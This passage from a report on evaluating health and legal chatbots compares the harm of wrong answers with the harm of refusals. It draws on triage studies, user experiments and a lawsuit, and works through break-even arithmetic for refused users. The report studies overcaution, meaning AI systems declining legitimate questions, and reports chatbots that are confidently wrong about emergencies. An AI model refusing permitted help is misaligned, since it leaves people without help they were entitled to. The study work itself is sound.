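The 52% figure comes from only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that these were the only unambiguous emergencies among the 60 cases. Two described asthma attacks and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, which produced 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, including 28 about asthma.

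The original prompt also told the tool to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four emergencies to six general-purpose models in different formats, though they could not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| How the researchers asked | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free reply | 50% |
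| Patient's wording, reply with one letter | 21% |

Every free reply scored as a miss told the patient to get care the same day. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free replies gave advice that depended on something the patient could check or report, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scoring reduced each of these plans to a single level of urgency. Triage tests of this kind therefore can't measure whether a system that asks questions before it answers is safer, because they score its first message as its final answer.

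Studies of harm can test whether a system's stated confidence is a useful guide to when it should decline to answer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in about 96% of responses, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. A rule to decline when stated confidence was low would have prevented none of those errors.

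### Experiments with people

A chatbot can give good advice that the user ignores or misunderstands. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 adults in the UK in autumn 2024. Each participant played a patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home.

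| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with only part of the relevant information, and only seven of them added more later. The models' responses included a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

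The control group is the best available stand-in for refused users, because most of its members searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and its members chose the right action about as often. On this evidence, the chatbot users would have lost little without the chatbot. This favours declining to answer, and it contrasts with the NOHARM reference based on the assumption that an unanswered patient does nothing.

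However, the scenarios covered common conditions that are easy to look up, and the models are now old. Nobody in the control group had just been refused an answer, and a refusal might discourage some people from looking further. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a case, so their choices show what they thought a patient should do rather than what they would do if they were in pain late at night. The later NOHARM trial with GPT-5.4 found that giving physicians AI assistance did reduce the potential for harm.

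Bean and colleagues also tried to predict their results without human participants. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were poor predictors. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while real users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients, played by another model, did better than people and failed on different scenarios. A developer who tests a refusal policy only on simulated patients could therefore badly misjudge how real patients will respond.

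### What happens after a refusal

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 599 participants to systems that refused no questions, a few or many. Each participant rated 18 responses to general questions on subjects including health, law and finance. Some of the refusals came with a reason.

Participants liked correct answers best, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare. The system's refusals also didn't make participants trust its other answers more. A developer who uses satisfaction ratings to choose between systems will therefore tend to pick one that guesses instead of refusing.

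The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show what refused users do next. No published trial in medicine or law appears to have assigned people with real problems to either a system that answers or one that declines, and then followed them. The British housing chatbot trial described earlier will measure a real outcome, but it compares access to a restricted chatbot with no access, rather than with access to an unrestricted one.

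Other experiments cover parts of the gap. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect held even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers earned a reward. A wrong answer may therefore harm a user by removing a doubt that would have sent them to a pharmacist. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two versions of an assistant, one that answered at once and one that first sought more context. The researchers interviewed them about the experience in one-hour sessions, which were too short to show whether anyone's health improved.

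### Incident reports after release

Incident reports record real harm, but they miss most of it. Draelos and colleagues observe that after a catastrophe, people are unlikely to search the patient's chatbot history. Someone in hospital with kidney failure may mention taking ibuprofen but not the chatbot's advice that it was safe. Reports also don't show how many people used the system, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. Ten injuries among 1,000 users would be much more alarming than ten among ten million.

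Legal errors are more visible because a judge and an opponent read what the user files. Courts have penalised people without lawyers for citing invented cases, as Escher and colleagues note. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff is an insurer rather than the claimant who took ChatGPT's advice. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising the claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

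Escher and colleagues also cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. Such a comparison uses real results, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because people who use a chatbot may have weaker cases or less help to begin with.

Harm from refusals leaves almost no record. A tenant who moved out on day 14 of her notice because a chatbot wouldn't discuss it has no wrong answer to show a reporter or a court. A developer who judges a system by its incident reports will therefore see the harm from answering much more clearly than the harm from refusing.

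### A sound evaluation

An evaluation that could fairly compare an open system with a restricted one would need five things:

1. **Real questions.** Researchers at Duke University collected 11,000 health conversations and found that patients' questions look nothing like exam questions, according to Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*. Patients often assume a diagnosis and ask for the dose of a drug to treat it. In law, 1,252 people sent 3,847 questions to GPT-4 through a Czech legal aid centre in 2023, as *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) describes, though that study analysed the questions and not what happened to the people.
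2. **All four outcomes.** For every refusal, someone has to check whether the collection contained the answer. Otherwise a false abstention looks the same as a justified one. A risk-coverage curve is not enough, because it leaves out what happens to the people behind the unanswered questions.
3. **Severity weights.** One scale of severity should cover both wrong answers and missing ones.
4. **Follow-up of refused users.** The evaluators should contact a sample of them after a few days and ask whether they found help, what it was and what they did.
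5. **Results by group.** People with and without a doctor or lawyer need separate figures, as do people who write in different languages.

A hypothetical case shows why it matters to follow up the people a system refuses to answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their medicines. An open system answers all of them, and 8 come to harm. A restricted system answers 500, and 1 comes to harm. Of the 500 it refuses, those who find help elsewhere come to no harm, but 5% of the rest do.

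If N refused users find no other help, the restricted system's total is 1 + 0.05N. The two systems do equal harm when

1 + 0.05N = 8, so N = 140.

The restricted system does less harm than the open system if fewer than 28% of the 500 refused users are left without help, and more harm if the share is higher. An audit of the answers alone would show 8 injuries from the open system and 1 from the restricted system, so the restricted system would look safer in either case.

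The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the injuries from going without help are twice as serious as the other injuries, it falls to 70 people, or 14%. If the help that people find elsewhere harms 1% of them, it falls to 50 people, or 10%. But if only 2% of those left without help come to harm, it rises to 350 people, or 70%.

An average can also hide the fact that one group is worse off. Suppose half of the 1,000 users have a regular doctor and half do not, and that each system answers, refuses and makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. The groups differ only in how many users find no other help after a refusal.

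| | Refused and found no help | Expected harm, open system | Expected harm, restricted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a doctor | 25 of 250 (10%) | 4 | 1.75 |
| Has no doctor | 100 of 250 (40%) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Everyone | 125 of 500 (25%) | 8 | 7.25 |

The restricted system does slightly less harm overall but more harm to people without a doctor. Reporting only the bottom row would hide this difference.

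A randomised trial could measure the harm directly, but it would need about 5,800 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 4 injuries per 1,000 people at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Measuring the share of users who find no help after the system refuses to answer them takes far fewer people. A random sample of 300 refused users would estimate that share to within about five percentage points, although those who found no help may be the hardest to reach afterwards.
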